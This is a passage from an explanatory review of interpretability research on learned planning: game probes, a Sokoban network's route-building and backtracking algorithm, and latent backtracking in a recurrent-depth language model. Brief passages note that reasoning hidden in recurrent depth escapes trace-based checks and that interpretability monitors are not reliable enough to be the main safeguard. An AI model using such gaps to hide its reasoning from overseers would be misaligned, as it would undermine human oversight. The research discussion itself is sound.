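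The models' behaviour supports this. Turning or reflecting a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the best strategy, but the model chose matching moves on such boards only 57% of the time. However, Nagar and Tan read the activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so their probes would have missed any threat it worked out in its trace. The study therefore shows that training didn't make strategic concepts easier to read from the activations at that point, but not that the models failed to use them later.

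### A planning algorithm learned from reward

Researchers have a much more detailed description of a strategy learned by a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one bad push can make a level impossible to solve. The network has only 1.29 million parameters and never trained on human text or games. Its reward was +10 for finishing a level, +1 for each box pushed onto a target, −1 for each box pushed off one, and −0.1 per step. It had no built-in simulator or search program, so any ability to plan must have come from training.

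Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, trained probes to predict, from each square's activation, which way the network would next push a box there. Together, the predictions formed routes that grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets until they met. To test whether these routes guided the network's moves, the researchers steered it towards the longer route in levels designed to have both a short and a long solution. Depending on the layer, the network pushed a box along the longer route in 56–81% of cases, compared with 4–32% when they steered it with random vectors.

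The researchers also took copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training and gave them extra time to compute before their first move. Copies with clearer internal plans benefited more from the extra time, which suggests that the plans and the ability to use more computation developed together.

The trained network also takes extra steps to gain time for planning. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that the network sometimes walks in a circle at the start of a level without touching a box, even though every step reduces its reward by 0.1 points. Its plan improved about 60% faster per step during these circles than at comparable moments. When the researchers gave it six extra rounds of computation at the start, about 75% of the early circles disappeared. The network had learned from reward to delay an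 irreversible move until its plan was better, much as a language model can improve its answer by writing more first.

Their study also shows the limits of probes. A probe for the player's path made good predictions, but changing the activation along the probe's direction altered the next move as intended in only 7% of cases, compared with 49% for the paths of the boxes.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, then traced the algorithm in the network's parameters. The network stores its plan in several grids laid over the board. In a grid for "right", for instance, a high value on a square means that the network plans to push a box right from there. The plan develops as follows:

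1. The network marks a few squares next to each box and target.
2. Learned connections extend each route by one square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The connections for going straight are stronger than those for turning.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. These spread back along the route, erase its last few steps and let another route grow. This is the network's form of backtracking.
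4. If two directions compete on the same square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins.

In one level, a planned route grew backward from the target, went up, turned along a wall and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back to the last junction, and a route in the other direction replaced it. When the researchers made the negative values positive, the planned route went straight through the wall, which shows that the negative values caused the backtracking in that level.

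The researchers found further evidence by wiping information the network had stored from earlier steps. Wiping it from the 59 grids that hold the plan reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while wiping it from the 37 other grids reduced the share by 10.5%. Wiping only 37 of the plan grids, chosen at random, reduced it by 41.3%. Copies of the network saved during training showed that the competition between directions had appeared after about 19 million of the 2 billion training steps. Four more networks, trained from different random starting points, developed the same kind of connections.

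Taufeeque and colleagues used their knowledge of the algorithm to predict when it would play less than optimally. The network tends to choose the route that connects first, rather than comparing the lengths of complete routes. The first to connect is usually the shorter one because both grow at about the same speed. So the researchers planted two unfinished routes, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each two squares from completion. The network chose the longer one, which takes six more pushes and so lowers the score by at least 0.6 points.

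Its plans also fade over long distances. It trained on boards of 10×10 squares and can solve simple zigzag levels of up to 15×15, but it fails at 16×16 and above, however much extra time it gets. Multiplying one set of its connection weights by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25×25. This adjustment gave the network a better algorithm for large boards, which its training on small boards had not rewarded. Larger multipliers sometimes trapped its plans in loops.

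The account doesn't yet explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes, or why moving the player by one square sometimes changes the plan for no good reason. The 2024 study tentatively concluded that the network doesn't search by comparing several plans, partly because the benefit of extra time didn't match how much work a standard search program needed. That conclusion changed when the later study found the mechanism by which competing routes suppress each other. Failing to find a mechanism is therefore weak evidence that none exists, even in a network this small.

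### Reasoning without text

The Sokoban network passes its activations through the same layers several times before each move. A language model can also use this design, called recurrent depth, to do more computation before it writes the next token.

In *Emergent Search and Backtracking in Latent Reasoning Models*, Cui and Ye (2026) studied Huginn-0125, a language model of this kind with 3.5 billion parameters. It has two initial layers, a repeatable block of four layers, and two final layers. Because its training used different numbers of repetitions, the final layers can turn the activation into an answer after any repetition. Cui and Ye asked it 260 four-option multiple-choice questions and recorded its preferred answer after each of 30 repetitions.

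Cui and Ye counted a case as backtracking if the model preferred one answer for at least three repetitions in a row, later preferred another for at least three, and ended with that one. This happened in 32% of cases. For example, when asked what starfish are classified as, the model first favoured "fish" and then changed to "echinoderm". In 72% of the cases with backtracking, the model abandoned the wrong option closest in meaning to the question. Cui and Ye compare this with a chance level of 25%. Since their figures divide all the abandoned answers among three wrong options, 33% would be fairer, but 72% is well above either.

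It is less clear how much the changes helped. The model switched to the right answer in 52% of cases with backtracking, so it was often still wrong afterwards. Cui and Ye report 34% higher accuracy when the model backtracked than when it didn't, but the questions may have differed in ways that affected both backtracking and accuracy. They also report one result inconsistently. In the summary, they write that the search was 54% shorter when the wrong options were implausible. In the main text, they write that it was 54% longer when the wrong options were plausible, which would make it only 35% shorter when they were implausible.

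The paper doesn't mention any training on outcome rewards, so it can't show that the model learned to backtrack from reward. It suggests that something like backtracking can arise when a network refines an answer over many rounds. A quick association may dominate at first and then be replaced by a better match, even if the model hasn't learned a general strategy for checking its work.

OpenAI uses recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra, which makes methods that look inside the network more important for understanding leading models. The text shows only what a model writes between rounds of internal computation, so if the model considers and rejects an approach before writing the next token, counting uses of "wait" or testing shortened traces won't reveal it. In most other reasoning models, the extra work seems to happen largely in the text. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that these models use about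 as many layers as their base models, and that their gains come from longer traces.

Recurrent depth also changes what a model can do without writing out its steps. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved that following a chain takes written steps, but their proof assumes a fixed number of layers. That assumption doesn't hold for a model that can repeat its layers more often on longer chains, so such a model might follow the links internally. Researchers would then need to look for its strategy in the activations from each repetition. How much of GPT-6 Astra's reasoning happens there is still unknown and can't be determined from its traces.

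### Tests that could settle the question

A circuit is a group of connected parts that together carry out a task. Researchers could test whether reward created a strategy by identifying its circuit in the trained model, then looking for it in the base model and in copies saved during training. If the whole circuit is already in the base model and works when something activates it, training mainly made the strategy more common. If the base model has only the parts, training connected them. The Llama study found one such part, but without copies saved during training, nobody can tell when training connected the parts.

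The merged steps in Abdulsalam and colleagues' invented grammar, such as qiq → a, would be a good place to start because the training text contained none of them. The model may carry out both original steps inside the network and leave out the text between them, or it may have learned a separate shortcut. Researchers could distinguish these explanations with a patch that changed only the result of the hidden first step.

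They should also remove the circuit and see whether the strategy disappears. For a fair test, they should compare this with removing other parts of similar size, as in the Sokoban study, and include tasks that don't require the strategy. For a habit such as backtracking, they should also measure accuracy. If the model stops backtracking but solves just as many problems, the backtracking may have been only a habit of writing. If accuracy falls most on problems where the first approach usually fails, the backtracking was probably useful.

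Sokoban would also allow a comparison with the best possible strategy. *SokoBench* (2026), a set of Sokoban tests for language models, points out that exact solvers can check a player's solutions and that large levels have no simple pattern to repeat. Solvers can therefore measure how many unnecessary moves a network makes, and studying its circuit can show why it makes them. Knowing the network's algorithm can also reveal mistakes that ordinary tests rarely expose, which is how Taufeeque and colleagues found the case with the two planted routes.

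Researchers probably can't do all this for a leading language model. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that a complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Anthropic's interpretability team has moved from trying to explain networks fully towards safety work that could produce benefits within 18 months. It has had more success with tools that translate internal activity into text. Anthropic now uses monitors based on these tools in production, but the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

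Such translations could suggest where to look for a strategy, but researchers would still have to change the activations to find out whether the model relies on what the translation describes. They can do this without a complete account of the network. Tracing a single well-identified answer-checking circuit from the base model to the end of training would show more about where answer-checking came from than another comparison of finished models.
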